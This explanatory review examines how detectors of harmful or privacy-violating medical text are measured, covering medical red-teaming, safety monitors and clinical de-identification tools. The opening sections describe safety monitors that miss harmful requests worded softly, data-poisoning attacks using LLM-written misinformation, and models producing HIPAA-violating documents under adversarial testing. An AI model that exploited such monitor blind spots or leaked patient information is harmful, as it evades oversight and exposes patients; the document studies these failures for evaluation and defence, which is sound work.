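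Some detectors look for a missing warning instead of a mistake. *Detecting sensitive medical responses in general purpose large language models* (Lopez-Martinez and Bafna, 2025) tests a small language model, Flan-T5, as a detector of unvetted medical advice that doesn't tell the user to consult a professional. This is useful for checking whether a chatbot follows a policy, but its definition excludes a wrong dose followed by "ask your doctor".

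### The "red flag" hypothesis

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* suggests that such misses may occur because many safeguards are "overly dependent on 'red flag' cues", such as forbidden words, and so miss harm that reads like ordinary medical writing. The researchers got GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 50,000 articles of medical misinformation for less than $100. One model's compliance doesn't show what its safeguards were reacting to, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

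Later results give it some support. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of 647 harmful requests in their softest wording and 94% in their bluntest. In the study by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool blocked 46% of the harmful medical queries but reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers by only about a tenth, from 20.7% to 18.5%. Qwen would probably have handled most of the blocked queries safely anyway.

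However, the three open guards in that study blocked nearly all of the harmful queries, including many in professional or forensic language, so they can't be relying only on a short list of forbidden words. But those queries asked for help with poisoning, sexual assault and similar crimes, so a detector could still identify them by subject. The study did not test whether the guards would flag a dangerously wrong answer to an innocent question.

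Catching that kind of error requires medical facts. The data-poisoning researchers built a detector that uses GPT-4 to break a text into simple claims, each linking two medical concepts, and flags as suspect any claim it can't find in a database of 416,302 known relationships. Like garak's check for invented software packages, it depends on how complete the reference list is. Another large medical database, UMLS, contained only about 11% of the true, harmless relationships the researchers tested, so a detector using it would have flagged most correct statements. Negative claims also need separate treatment, because such databases record that a drug treats a disease but seldom that it doesn't.

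### The 86% privacy figure

Medical red-teaming can also produce very high failure rates, and it takes some work to tell how much of the rate comes from the detector. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tests 15 language models with DAS, a system in which other language models write and adapt the attacks, and reports privacy leaks in 86% of scenarios.

The figure comes from 81 requests that a model could not fulfil without breaking HIPAA (the US health-privacy law) or the GDPR (the EU's data-protection law). They cover eight kinds of violation, including posting patient information on social media, sending it to the wrong person and sharing more than necessary. One example is a sick note that includes the patient's diagnosis. On average, the models failed on 86.46% of these requests before any attack, although the paper's abstract says that the leaks "were elicited".

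In at least some scenarios, the user supplies the patient's details, so a leak means the model wrote a document that would break the rules if the user sent it, not that it revealed another patient's records. The 86% doesn't measure how often models leak information in ordinary clinical work, because every request in the test was designed to elicit a leak. A general instruction to follow privacy law reduced the average to 66.75%.

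The prompts also told the models to output only the requested text. This could have stopped a model from objecting, so Pan and colleagues repeated the test without that instruction. The rate fell only to 84.00%.

GPT-4o judged each response, scoring it 1 if it improperly shared protected health information or clearly disregarded privacy rules, 0 if the tested model refused or removed everything that identified the patient, and 0.5 if the removal was partial or the case was ambiguous. The methods section describes results only as safe or unsafe and doesn't explain how the 0.5s were counted. The average of 86.46% over 1,215 responses (15 models times 81 requests) corresponds to 1,050.5 leaks, which suggests that each 0.5 counted as half a leak.

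To check the judge, two physicians independently labelled 200 responses. They disagreed on only four, and the judge matched their final labels on 186 (93%). A judge built on Claude also agreed closely with GPT-4o. The researchers also wrote a pattern-matching program to search for identifiers, which was right on 162 of the 200 (81%).

The 81% is less impressive given that a detector that always gave the more common verdict would have been right about 70% of the time. The 70% estimate comes from the physicians' four disagreements and their published kappa of 0.952, a measure of agreement beyond chance. Pattern matching can find a name but can't determine whether the recipient is entitled to see it. It probably reached 81% because almost any identifier was a violation in these scenarios.

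Pan and colleagues don't say how many of the judge's 14 errors were false positives. If the judge was also wrong on 7% of the direct requests, the true average failure rate would be between about 79% and 93%. Allowing for the small sample widens this range to roughly 75% to 98%. The physicians checked responses to adversarial prompts, so the judge's error rate on direct requests could be different, but it would have to be far higher for the true failure rate to be low when the reported one is 86%. The 86% figure depends much more on the choice of scenarios than on the judge.

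The detector matters more for the study's hallucination rate, which covers false medical claims, faulty reasoning and similar errors. This detector, a group of language models working together, was right on only 81.9% of 260 labelled examples. The published averages, 62.6% for nine proprietary models and 72.5% for six open ones, give an overall rate of about 67%, but the paper reports 74%. The difference is probably due to a statistical correction for the detector's errors, which Pan and colleagues applied to hallucinations but not to privacy. Applying that correction with the published accuracy and recall gives about 74%.

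The accuracy of that correction depends on the error rates it uses. The labelled hallucinations came from tests of older GPT models, and the correct answers were ones physicians had approved as nearly ideal. Telling the two apart may be easier than finding a subtle mistake in an otherwise good answer from a newer model. The researchers also put ten of the labelled hallucinations into the detector's instructions as examples. If they left those ten in the test set, the measured recall is slightly too high.

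## The MIT de-identification program and its two error rates

De-identification is more clearly defined than harm detection, since US law lists most of what a hospital must remove from a record before sharing it freely. In 2008 a group at MIT published a program that removes these identifiers from medical notes. The group also reported how often the program missed an identifier and how often it removed text that identifies nobody, a false positive that researchers call over-redaction.

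### What the law requires

HIPAA stops restricting a medical record once the record no longer identifies anyone. The eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* gives hospitals two ways to meet this standard. An expert can analyse the data and find that the risk of someone identifying a patient is "very small". Or, under the method known as safe harbor, the hospital can remove 18 types of identifier, provided it doesn't actually know that what remains could identify someone.

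The 18 types include names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, most places smaller than a state, dates more specific than a year, and ages over 89. They apply to the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient. The last type is any other unique number, characteristic or code.

HHS, the US health department, puts no number on "very small" and warns that some risk remains with either method. In its guidance, HHS allows doctors' names to stay and applies the same rules to free text as to labelled fields, though it acknowledges that "5/97" could be a date or a ratio. Some cases depend on context. A hospital must delete a remark that the patient is executive vice president of the state university, but it may keep a stand-alone "Newark, NJ" if nobody can tell whether that is the patient's address or the site of a car accident.

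Neither method sets a minimum recall, so a program's error rates cannot settle by themselves whether its output is legally de-identified.

### How the program works

*Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) describes a program for MIMIC II, a research database of intensive-care patients. Much of the database's text is nursing notes, which are full of abbreviations, misspellings and broken grammar. The program relies on word lists, patterns and checks of the neighbouring words, and uses no machine learning.

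One set of lists holds the names of the database's own patients and staff. A second holds names and places that might be identifiers, including names from the US census. A third holds words that often appear next to an identifier, such as "Dr." or "daughter", and a fourth holds ordinary English words and medical terms. If a census name is also in the fourth set, the program treats it as ambiguous and removes it only when the context suggests a person, such as after "Mr." or beside another possible name. The program removes unambiguous names wherever they appear.

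If "Wilson" is ambiguous, the program should remove it from "Mr. Wilson" and keep it in "Wilson's disease", a disorder in which copper builds up in the body. But if the patient is named Wilson, the program could remove the name from the diagnosis too, because it removes every name identified as the patient's. It also searches each patient's notes for names it has already found there. Going by that description, one mention of a visit from a Mr. Wilson could cause the program to remove "Wilson" from "Wilson's disease" in the rest of the patient's notes. The researchers added phrases such as "Wilson's disease" and "Parkinson's tremor" to some of their test notes, but they don't give separate results for those phrases.

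Numbers can also be ambiguous, so the program checks the words near them. It treats three digits, a hyphen and four more digits as a phone number, unless a term such as "Tidal Volume" comes first. Tidal volume is the amount of air in a breath, and a range such as 400-1000 millilitres looks like a local phone number. The program treats a number from 90 to 125 as an age only if it appears near words such as "years old".

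The context checks also create errors. Nurses write "PERL, MAE" to record that a patient's pupils react to light and that all the limbs move. Both abbreviations are possible names, so the program treats them as a surname and a first name and removes them. It usually keeps "MAE" when it appears alone.

The program replaces most identifiers with a tag that gives their category. But researchers need to know how much time passed between events, so the program moves all of a patient's dates into the future by the same random number of days.

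### 59 misses and 576 false alarms

To score the program, three clinicians independently marked the identifiers in a set of nursing notes. An early, very sensitive version of the program then searched for any they had missed, and a fourth clinician settled disagreements. The set has 2,434 notes on 163 patients, with about 334,000 words and 1,779 identifiers. The researchers added 211 of these identifiers to make the test harder.

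The program had a recall of 0.967, a precision of 0.749 and a false-positive rate of about 0.002. It found 1,720 identifiers and missed 59. Those 1,720 were 74.9% of everything it removed, so it must have removed about 2,296 items, about 576 of them wrongly. These counts are approximate because the table treats each identifier as one word.

| | Identifier | Other word |
|---|---|---|
| Program removes it | 1,720 | 576 |
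| Program keeps it | 59 | 331,645 |

The program's accuracy is 99.8%, but a program that removed nothing would score 99.5%, because only about one word in 190 is an identifier. Because identifiers are so rare, the false-positive rate is only 0.2% even though a quarter of the removals are wrong. Anyone who used the program to count identifiers would get 2,296, which is 29% too many.

The false alarms did little damage. About 38% were numbers, mostly measurements that the database also stores elsewhere, and many of the others were misspelt words such as "hass" for "has". The five words that the program most often removed by mistake accounted for only 28 of the errors, so a very short list of exceptions would have prevented few of them.

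The number of identifiers the program misses depends heavily on the local lists it is given. For the main test, the researchers gave it the names of the patients, staff, nearby towns and hospitals. They then ran it again with only general lists of names and major cities.

| Type of identifier | Number in the notes | Missed with local lists | Missed without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' names | 54 | 0 | 1 |
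| Patients' initials | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Relatives' names | 175 | 4 | 5 |
| Clinicians' names | 593 | 3 | 16 |
| Dates with a day or month | 482 | 26 | 26 |
| Years alone | 46 | 11 | 11 |
| Places and hospitals | 367 | 10 | 231 |
| Phone numbers | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Ages over 89 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclassified | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 1,779 | 59 | 295 |

(The paper prints 24 missed clinicians' names in the second test, but its recall and its total both fit 16.)

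Without the local lists, misses rose fivefold and recall fell to 0.834. Precision slipped only to 0.725, and the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.002. Nearly all the new misses were places. People's names tend to follow a title or a word such as "husband", but staff often shorten a hospital's name to its initials, which no general list would contain.

The researchers classified about 43 of the 59 misses in the main test as types of information that the law covers. The others were clinicians' names, years and patients' initials, which the program tries to remove as an extra precaution. HHS, however, says that a record containing patients' initials does not meet the safe-harbor standard.

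### Comparison with clinicians

On the same notes, single clinicians' recall ranged from 0.63 to 0.94, with a mean of 0.81. Their mean precision was 0.98. An average clinician would therefore have missed about 338 identifiers, compared with 59 for the program, and wrongly removed about 29 words, compared with 576. Pooling the marks of two clinicians raised mean recall to 0.94, and pooling three raised it to 0.98.

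This comparison somewhat favors the program, because its developers had tuned it on these same notes and the clinicians had not practiced on them. Still, reading the whole database by hand would have been impractical. The program went on to process about 220 million words, which would take about 180 hours at its published speed and about 12,000 hours for one person working at the clinicians' measured speed of 18,000 words an hour.

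### Fresh notes, with half the errors counted

To test the program on unfamiliar text, the researchers took another 1,836 notes (296,400 words) from 123 patients. An early version of the program removed the identifiers it found, and 14 reviewers searched the results for any it had missed. The reviewer who found the most won a cash reward.

The reviewers marked only misses. Nobody counted the identifiers that the program had correctly removed, so the researchers had to estimate recall from the earlier set, where there were about 474 identifiers per 100,000 words before they added the difficult ones. The program missed about 27 per 100,000 in the fresh notes:

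estimated recall = 1 − 27 / 474 = 0.943

This estimate assumes that identifiers were equally common in both sets and that the reviewers found everything. Each note apparently had one reviewer, and if the reviewers overlooked 19% of the identifiers the program left in, as an average clinician would, recall would be nearer 0.93. Gaps in reference labels can distort results far more than this. The paper's abstract also gives 90 misses, while its results section gives 78. The 90 may be a slip, because it matches a rate of 27 per 100,000 words in the 334,000 words of the first set. Using 78 misses hardly changes the estimate.

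The test doesn't measure precision, because nobody checked what the program had removed. Annotators in the Coin Flip audit read only flagged responses, so that audit can't measure recall.

The misses included 4 full names, 14 surnames and 31 first names. According to the abstract, none of the missed names belonged to a patient, but the detailed results state this only for the full names and surnames. The program ran without the database's lists of patients and staff in this test, which may partly explain the drop from 0.967 to 0.943.

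Neamatullah and colleagues concluded that their program was "probably insufficient" for releasing medical records to the public. They share the processed notes only with selected research groups that sign an agreement, and they think human oversight is probably necessary too. If the rate from the fresh notes held across all 220 million words, about 59,000 identifiers would remain. Even perfect recall might not be enough. They imagine a note, with no name or numerical date, saying that a tornado blew away the patient's trailer on the night before Christmas. A news search could reveal who the patient was.

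### From missed identifiers to exposed patients

A patient cares less about the share of identifiers a program misses than about whether any of the misses are in their own record. The 59 misses in the first set could all be in the records of a few patients with long stays, or they could be spread across 59 of the 163 patients (36%). Neamatullah and colleagues don't report how the misses were distributed among patients.

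A rough guess is possible. The patients had about 11 identifiers each on average. If each identifier had the same 3.3% chance of slipping through, independently of the others, the share of patients with at least one miss would be

1 − (1 − 0.033)¹¹ ≈ 31%

or about 50 people. The real number is probably lower, because some patients had far more notes than others and because a program that misses a name once may well miss it again in the same record.

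*A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification* (Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) proposes scoring recall for each document as all or nothing. If a document mentions a patient's surname ten times and the program removes nine, its recall for that document is zero, because the remaining mention is enough to identify the patient. The researchers tested a rule-based program on a standard set of hospital records, with one document per patient.

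| | Recall per identifier | Share of documents with no miss |
|---|---|---|
| ID numbers | 84% | 60% |
| Names | 79% | 36% |
| All direct identifiers | 80% | 19% |

The first column barely changes when more types of identifier are included, but the second can only fall, because each new type gives the program another chance to fail. The invented names in these records are unrealistic, which may have made them unusually hard for the program to recognise, so the gap between the columns is more informative than the low figures.

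All-or-nothing scoring suits direct identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, which can identify a person alone. Dates and towns are indirect identifiers, and Scaiano and colleagues assume that at least two of them must leak from the same document to identify someone. For direct identifiers, they calculate the chance that a document leaks at least one as

P = 1 − Π (1 − wᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

where wᵢ is the share of documents that contain identifiers of type i, rᵢ is the all-or-nothing recall for that type, and Π means multiplying the brackets for all the types. Suppose every document contains names, with a recall of 0.95, and 30% contain phone numbers, with a recall of 0.90. Then P is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 7.9%.

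Their distinction makes the MIT result look better. Six of the 59 misses were relatives' names or patients' initials, which could expose at most six patients. Three were clinicians' names. The other 50 were mostly dates and places, and at most 25 patients could have had two or more of these missed. The upper limit is then 31 exposed patients, or 19%, instead of 36%.

Even a missed name may be harmless. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* describes 71 reports of suspected drug side effects that contained names. A newer program left at least part of a name in 13 of them, a recall of 82% per report. When experts read the 13, they found a direct identifier in one and an indirect identifier in two. The text left in the other ten, such as a pair of initials, would not have identified anyone. Counting per record is closer to what patients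 care about than counting per identifier, but it still doesn't measure how many people a reader could identify.

### Hiding the misses among invented names

The tags that the MIT program inserts make any name it misses easy to spot. If a note has tags in place of five names and then mentions "Doris", a reader can tell that Doris is a real name. A missed date could be worse, because the program shifts the other dates into the future. A reader who can match the real date with the shifted date of the same event can work out the shift and undo it for all of that patient's dates.

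Other programs replace identifiers with realistic surrogates, such as invented names, so that a reader cannot tell which names are real. *Hiding in plain sight* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2013) estimates that this could raise the effective recall of a good program from between 94% and 98% to above 99%. Scaiano and colleagues account for the effect with a factor, h, the chance that an attacker recognises a leaked identifier as real. They set h at 0.1, based on earlier experiments. In the example with names and phone numbers, this cuts the risk from 7.9% to 0.8%.

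They apply the factor only when recall is high enough, at least 0.9 for direct identifiers. Otherwise a program that leaked a name from 60% of documents would seem to have a risk of only 6%.

They also multiply by the chance that anyone will try to identify a patient. For 120 documents from the University of Michigan, their program missed 2.4% of direct identifiers, but they estimated the risk from these at 0.74%. That reduction comes from assumptions about attackers, and nobody tested those assumptions by trying to identify patients in the Michigan documents. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in a company that develops de-identification software.

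Surrogates may hide leaked identifiers better from people than from software. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* puts the chance of recognising a real identifier close to zero, citing two studies in which even clinicians reading their own patients' notes could hardly do it. But Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, cite research suggesting that a machine-learning attack could expose two thirds of the leaked identifiers. If h were two thirds, surrogates would raise an effective recall of 94% only to 96%.

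Osborne and colleagues trace part of the weakness to the fact that most programs give a patient the same false name throughout a document. If "Sandy" becomes "Sara" eleven times and the program misses the twelfth mention, the remaining "Sandy" is probably the real name. Their alternative chooses at random, at each mention, whether to repeat the last false name or draw a new one. Six mentions of Sandy might become Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria and Maria, and a leftover "Sandy" would look like another false name.

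They simulated both methods on hospital notes that contained, on average, over 300 identifiers that could each expose a patient on their own. When the program missed 0.1% of these, 27.1% of documents leaked with consistent surrogates and 0.1% with the coin-flip method. For the second figure, a document counts as leaked only if the real value appears more often than the most repeated surrogate. An attacker who could look up every phone number in a note might still find the real one, and the researchers did not test their method against real attackers.

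Changing a patient's name halfway through a note could also cause errors in software that analyses the text. Osborne and colleagues found no significant effect on a modern language model trained for the task, but an older program for finding genetic markers gave different results on 5 of 144 documents.

### Why recall comes first

De-identification researchers tend to accept many false alarms to avoid a miss, because a hospital can't take back a name once it has published it, while a researcher can usually manage without a few missing words. In *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling*, the researchers' ethics board told them that recall was the most important measure for patient privacy. Their program reached a recall of 98% with a precision of 62%. Compared with the seven teams in an earlier competition, it would have ranked first for recall and last for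 precision.

Its F1, the score by which garak's developers rank their detectors, was only 76%. The researchers preferred a version that gives recall more weight:

F₁₀ = 101 × precision × recall / (100 × precision + recall)

By this measure the program scored 98%, almost the same as its recall. The low precision hardly counts.

That weighting suits a filter, but a detector with the same recall and precision would overstate a model's failure rate by 58%.

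### The program in Ontario

*De-identification of primary care electronic medical records free-text data in Ontario, Canada* (Tu, Klein-Geltink and colleagues, 2010) describes adapting the MIT program to de-identify family doctors' records for use inside the researchers' own institute. The researchers cared more about keeping medical content than about catching every identifier. They switched off the removal of dates, ran the rest of the program and then modified it step by step.

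| Version | Records | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program, dates kept | 500 | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Ontario places, businesses and number formats added | 500 | 91.5% | 70.7% |
| Ontario names added | 500 | 90.9% | 71.5% |
| More diseases and signs named after people | 500 | 90.9% | 71.5% |
| Protection for acronyms and medical notation | 750 | 92.6% | 72.7% |
| "Do not remove" list added | 1,000 | 88.3% | 91.3% |
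| Final version, seven clinics | 700 | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| Final version, practice in another city | 500 | 80.2% | 87.4% |

In Ontario, recall began at 83.4%, more than 13 points below the 96.7% that the MIT group had reported. By coincidence, the MIT group also got 83.4% on its own notes without local lists. The two tests differ in other ways, but much of the drop in Ontario probably came from using American lists. Replacing them and adding Canadian number formats recovered about eight points.

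The original program recognized about 25 medical terms named after people. The researchers added 600 more, but the results didn't change, because terms like Wilson's disease were either rare in these records or already handled by other rules. Less obvious ambiguities caused more problems. The program mistook "fitness to drive" for a street address, and "G2P1A1", which records a woman's pregnancies, has the same pattern of letters and digits as a Canadian postal code.

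The largest gain in precision came from a list of drugs, body parts, acronyms and common clinical words that the program must never remove. For every 100 identifiers, false alarms fell from about 35 to 8, while misses rose from about 7 to 12. Tu and colleagues call the loss of recall slight. That description is fair for records that stay inside a secure institute, but for a public release, an increase of more than half in misses would be a serious drawback. The before and after figures also come from different numbers of records, so the list may not account for the whole change.

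Specificity depends on which items are counted, so a report should state what it counts. Tu and colleagues give the original program a specificity of 71.6%, while the MIT group's false-positive rate implies 99.8%, although precision was similar in the two studies. Tu and colleagues' figures are consistent only if about 46% of the scored items were identifiers, which can't be true of all the words in a medical record. The MIT group counted every ordinary word that its program left alone as a success, whereas Tu and colleagues evidently excluded most of those words.

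The final version kept most of its recall at the seven clinics but missed about one identifier in five at a practice in another city.

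## De-identification tools moved between hospitals

When Tu and colleagues moved the MIT program to Ontario, it caught fewer identifiers. Most newer tools learn from labelled notes and depend less on local word lists. But Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2019) noted in *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* that researchers have often trained and tested them at the same institution. At a new hospital, such a tool may miss more identifiers, remove more harmless text, or both.

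### Five tools on two sets of documents

Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, ran several tools on two very different sets of documents: 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, the successor to the intensive-care database for which the MIT group wrote its program, and 204 letters from doctors in Alberta, Canada, referring patients to rheumatologists. The real identifiers had already been removed from both sets, so the researchers filled the gaps with invented names, dates and numbers.

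Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, combines patterns with a general model that spots names. Deidentify pairs a neural network with patterns for identifiers such as dates and phone numbers. ClinicalBERT is a small language model trained on medical notes and then on i2b2, a standard set of labelled American hospital records. Llama 3.3, a general model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, received written instructions and one example, then rewrote each document with tags in place of the identifiers.

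The table gives results per token, which is roughly a word. The false-positive rates follow from the published counts.

| Tool | Recall, MIMIC-III | Recall, letters | Precision, MIMIC-III | Precision, letters | False-positive rate, MIMIC-III | False-positive rate, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 7.5% | 18.1% |
| Deidentify | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 1.1% | 11.9% |
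| ClinicalBERT | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.6% | 18.7% |
| ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.5% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 1.7% | 1.6% |

ClinicalBERT found nearly as large a share of the identifiers in the letters as in the discharge summaries, but its precision fell from 0.89 to 0.20. A hospital that checked only recall would have seen little change. The false-positive rate rose about 33-fold. Precision can also fall when identifiers are rarer, but they made up 4.7% of the tokens in both sets. Anyone using ClinicalBERT to count identifiers would have got 7% too many in the discharge summaries and nearly five times the true number in the letters.

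Accuracy is misleading here too. Presidio scored 0.82 on the letters, but a tool that removed nothing would have scored 0.95, higher than every tool in the table except Llama.

### Why precision fell

Much of the drop comes from a difference in definitions. When Aghakasiri and colleagues labelled the letters, they did not count the names and contact details of doctors and clinics as identifiers. ClinicalBERT was trained on data in which doctors' names were labelled as identifiers, so it removed them, and each removal counted as a false positive. In a sample of 500 false positives from ClinicalBERT with Presidio, 328 were details of doctors or clinics.

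The researchers also rescored 100 of the letters with those details counted as identifiers, and ClinicalBERT's precision rose to 0.49. Part of that rise came from identifiers making up a larger share of the tokens (12%), and the false-positive rate was still 13%. The definition of an identifier therefore explains much of the low precision, but ClinicalBERT still removed far more harmless text than it had in MIMIC-III.

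Llama's precision held steady partly because of the definition, too. The researchers had instructed it to leave doctors' names, ages and years alone, and had refined those instructions on a tenth of the letters. On the 100 rescored letters, its precision was 0.63 and its recall was 0.81, below ClinicalBERT's recall of 0.88. A language model has the advantage of being easier to redirect than a trained classifier, but the first comparison partly measured which tool had been given the labelling rules.

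Poor text quality is another likely cause. The letters were PDFs, some scanned or handwritten, and the researchers extracted the words with character-recognition software. The output was so garbled that a manual check of 300 supposed sentences found only 159 valid ones. A misread word often looks like an unfamiliar name. The MIT program removed "hass" for much the same reason.

ClinicalBERT also had an advantage on MIMIC-III, because its developers had used MIMIC-III notes in its first stage of training. It can't have memorised the invented identifiers, but it had probably learned the abbreviations and layout around them, which may have made its precision of 0.89 unusually high. This advantage is unlikely to be the main reason its precision fell, since Deidentify's fell almost as steeply and nothing in the paper suggests that Deidentify had trained on MIMIC-III. Nobody has tested the causes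 one at a time, for example by running the tools on clean typed copies of the same letters.

### Other hospitals, other errors

Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, tested the same version of ClinicalBERT on 3,650 radiology and pathology records from Oxford. It caught 96% of names, 93% of dates and 91% of medical record numbers. But 6,870 of the 6,901 names belonged to staff, and the Oxford labels counted staff names as names to remove. Under the Alberta definition, nearly every name the tool correctly removed would have been a false positive.

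Tools can also perform worse when they move between departments. In the Oxford study, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.95 on general pathology reports and 0.67 on X-ray reports about bones and joints. Unlike the pathology reports, the X-ray reports didn't follow a template, and they mentioned fractures named after people.

In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026), Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues trained a tool on notes from Antwerp University Hospital in Belgium, then tested it on 100 notes from a general practice. Recall fell from 98.9% to 87.0%, while the share of harmless text the tool removed hardly changed, from 0.24% to 0.29%. A second version, trained only on artificial notes in many different formats, had lower recall in the hospital (96.1%) but higher recall in the general practice (90.3%), where it also removed about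 four times as much harmless text as the first version. A general privacy detector from OpenAI removed 11.5% of the harmless text in the general-practice notes.

So a hospital can't tell in advance which kind of error will increase. It can guess which identifiers will cause trouble, because hospital names vary more from place to place than dates do. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Stanford notes. The model found 79% of hospital names in Stanford notes and 39% in i2b2. Its recall for ages in i2b2 was near zero, which they attribute to the two datasets' different definitions of which ages need removing.

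### What local tuning fixes

Some of these failures are easy to fix. In *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* (2020), Hartman, Howell and colleagues studied this at Google with an earlier kind of neural network. They trained one model on MIMIC-III discharge summaries and used it unchanged on radiology notes, where its recall was 65.7%. Of its 597 misses, 577 were the seven-digit record number at the top of every note. Adding one simple rule for that number raised recall to 99.4%.

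A model trained on i2b2 had a recall of only 76.6% on nursing notes from the MIT group's collection. Most of the misses were local terms such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit), which never appeared in i2b2. A list of such terms would have caught many of these misses.

Other misses remain even after full tuning. When Hartman and colleagues trained and tested their model on i2b2, it missed 116 of 15,201 identifiers. Fourteen of those were labelled "name": three doctors' initials, the "I" after a patient's surname, one labelling mistake, and nine names that are also dictionary words, as in "saw Guy in PT" and "Strong to cover for". The model also made the reverse mistake, such as removing "Bruce" from the Bruce protocol, a treadmill test for heart disease. Newer models use context better, but a terse note may not contain enough context for even a person to be sure.

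Tuning can also lower a tool's recall for some types of identifier. Kuo and colleagues adapted a tool called AnonCAT to the Oxford records by expanding its list of categories and training it on 365 labelled examples. Its recall for phone numbers rose from 24% to 99% because the training examples included the hospital's internal extensions, but its recall for names fell from 98% to 79%.

### When names are very rare

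Patients and health workers in the UK report suspected side effects to the Yellow Card scheme, and their reports seldom contain names. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* tested a tool on 5,042 of these reports. Those reports contained 179 name tokens among about 263,000 others, or roughly one in 1,500.

The tool caught 155 of the 179, a recall of 87%. It wrongly flagged 127 other tokens, a false-positive rate of 0.05%, so its precision was 155 out of 282, or 55%. The same tool had a precision of 98.7% on i2b2, where about one token in 70 is part of a name.

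Here, unlike in Alberta, the rarity of names was a major cause of the drop in precision, accounting for nearly half of the fall from 98.7% to 55%. If the tool had kept its i2b2 recall (97.2%) and false-positive rate (0.019%) on the Yellow Card reports, it would have caught about 174 names and wrongly flagged about 50 other tokens, a precision of 78%. The rest of the drop came from the tool's poorer performance on unfamiliar text.

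The researchers also added hand-written rules, such as flagging the words after "Dr." The rules caught two or three more name tokens, including a surname, but wrongly flagged about 320 more tokens, which lowered precision to 26%. Whether the rules were worth adding depends on what those 320 tokens were.

### What a wrong removal costs

Removing "thank" from a referral letter does no harm. Removing "stop" from "stop smoking" reverses the advice. Precision counts both as one false positive.

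Aghakasiri and colleagues tested how much the difference matters by sampling 500 false positives from each of three tools on each set of documents. A computer scientist and a physician decided which ones had changed clinically relevant information, such as a drug, a dose or part of the patient's history. Physicians rated each of these as high severity if the change could affect diagnosis or treatment, and low severity otherwise. The last column shows each tool's total false positives multiplied by the share of its sample that was clinically relevant.

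| Tool and documents | False positives | Clinically relevant, out of 500 | High severity, out of 500 | Estimated relevant total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT with Presidio, letters | 29,609 | 14 | 10 | 830 |
| Deidentify (modified), letters | 18,485 | 22 | 15 | 810 |
| Llama 3.3, letters | 2,404 | 89 | 67 | 430 |
| ClinicalBERT, MIMIC-III | 16,532 | 263 | 218 | 8,700 |
| Deidentify, MIMIC-III | 31,381 | 444 | 387 | 27,900 |
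| Llama 3.3, MIMIC-III | 50,158 | 252 | 195 | 25,300 |

On the letters, ClinicalBERT with Presidio had 12 times as many false positives as Llama but did only about twice as much clinical damage. Only 2.8% of its false positives removed clinically important information, compared with 17.8% of Llama's, because so many were doctors' phone numbers and clinic addresses. On MIMIC-III, Llama had 60% more false positives than Deidentify but probably removed slightly less clinically important information.

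These totals are a rough illustration. The sample had only 14 relevant cases, so sampling error alone means the 830 could be anywhere from about 500 to 1,400, and the 430 from about 350 to 510. The researchers also sampled "changes", while the totals count tokens, and one change may cover several tokens.

The samples also may not represent the totals well. About a third of the sampled false positives from ClinicalBERT with Presidio were something other than details of doctors or clinics, which would mean about 10,200 such errors in all 204 letters. But when the researchers rescored 100 of the letters, counting details of doctors and clinics as identifiers, 15,992 false positives remained. Those 100 letters can't contain more of these errors than all 204, so either the sample was unrepresentative or the second set of labels was incomplete. If the sample was unrepresentative, the true figure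 for clinical damage could be well above 830.

It seems safe to say that a count of false positives can be a poor guide to the harm they do, so errors need weighing as well as counting. The weights depend on how the records will be used. A doctor's address is worthless to someone studying drug side effects, but someone studying referral patterns may need it.

In the letters, Llama also missed fewer identifiers (66, against 284 for ClinicalBERT with Presidio), so it was better on both kinds of error. On MIMIC-III, ClinicalBERT on its own was better than Llama on both. When one tool is better on both, choosing between them doesn't require deciding how many lost drug names are as bad as one exposed patient.

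In the Yellow Card study, the tool left identifying text in three reports and put false positives in 156. An expert judged that about a fifth of those 156 had lost clinically relevant information, or about 31 reports, one in 160 of the total. The misses therefore did more harm than the false positives only if exposing a patient is more than about ten times as bad as losing clinically relevant information from a report. Many people would say that it is, especially if the reports are released publicly. The researchers had in mind sharing them with trusted drug-safety organisations, where a leak matters less.

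### Measuring the damage automatically

Expert review is slow, so researchers would like to automate it. One existing measure uses a model to predict diagnosis codes from a note before and after de-identification and checks whether they match. On the Alberta letters, Aghakasiri and colleagues found that this measure tended to give higher scores when people judged that less information had survived (a correlation of −0.34). The measure also ignores anything that doesn't affect a diagnosis code, such as a patient's job or family circumstances.

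Their replacement uses Llama 3.3 to compare short passages before and after de-identification and judge whether any clinical meaning has changed. Its correlation with human judgement was 0.78 on the letters and 0.40 on MIMIC-III.

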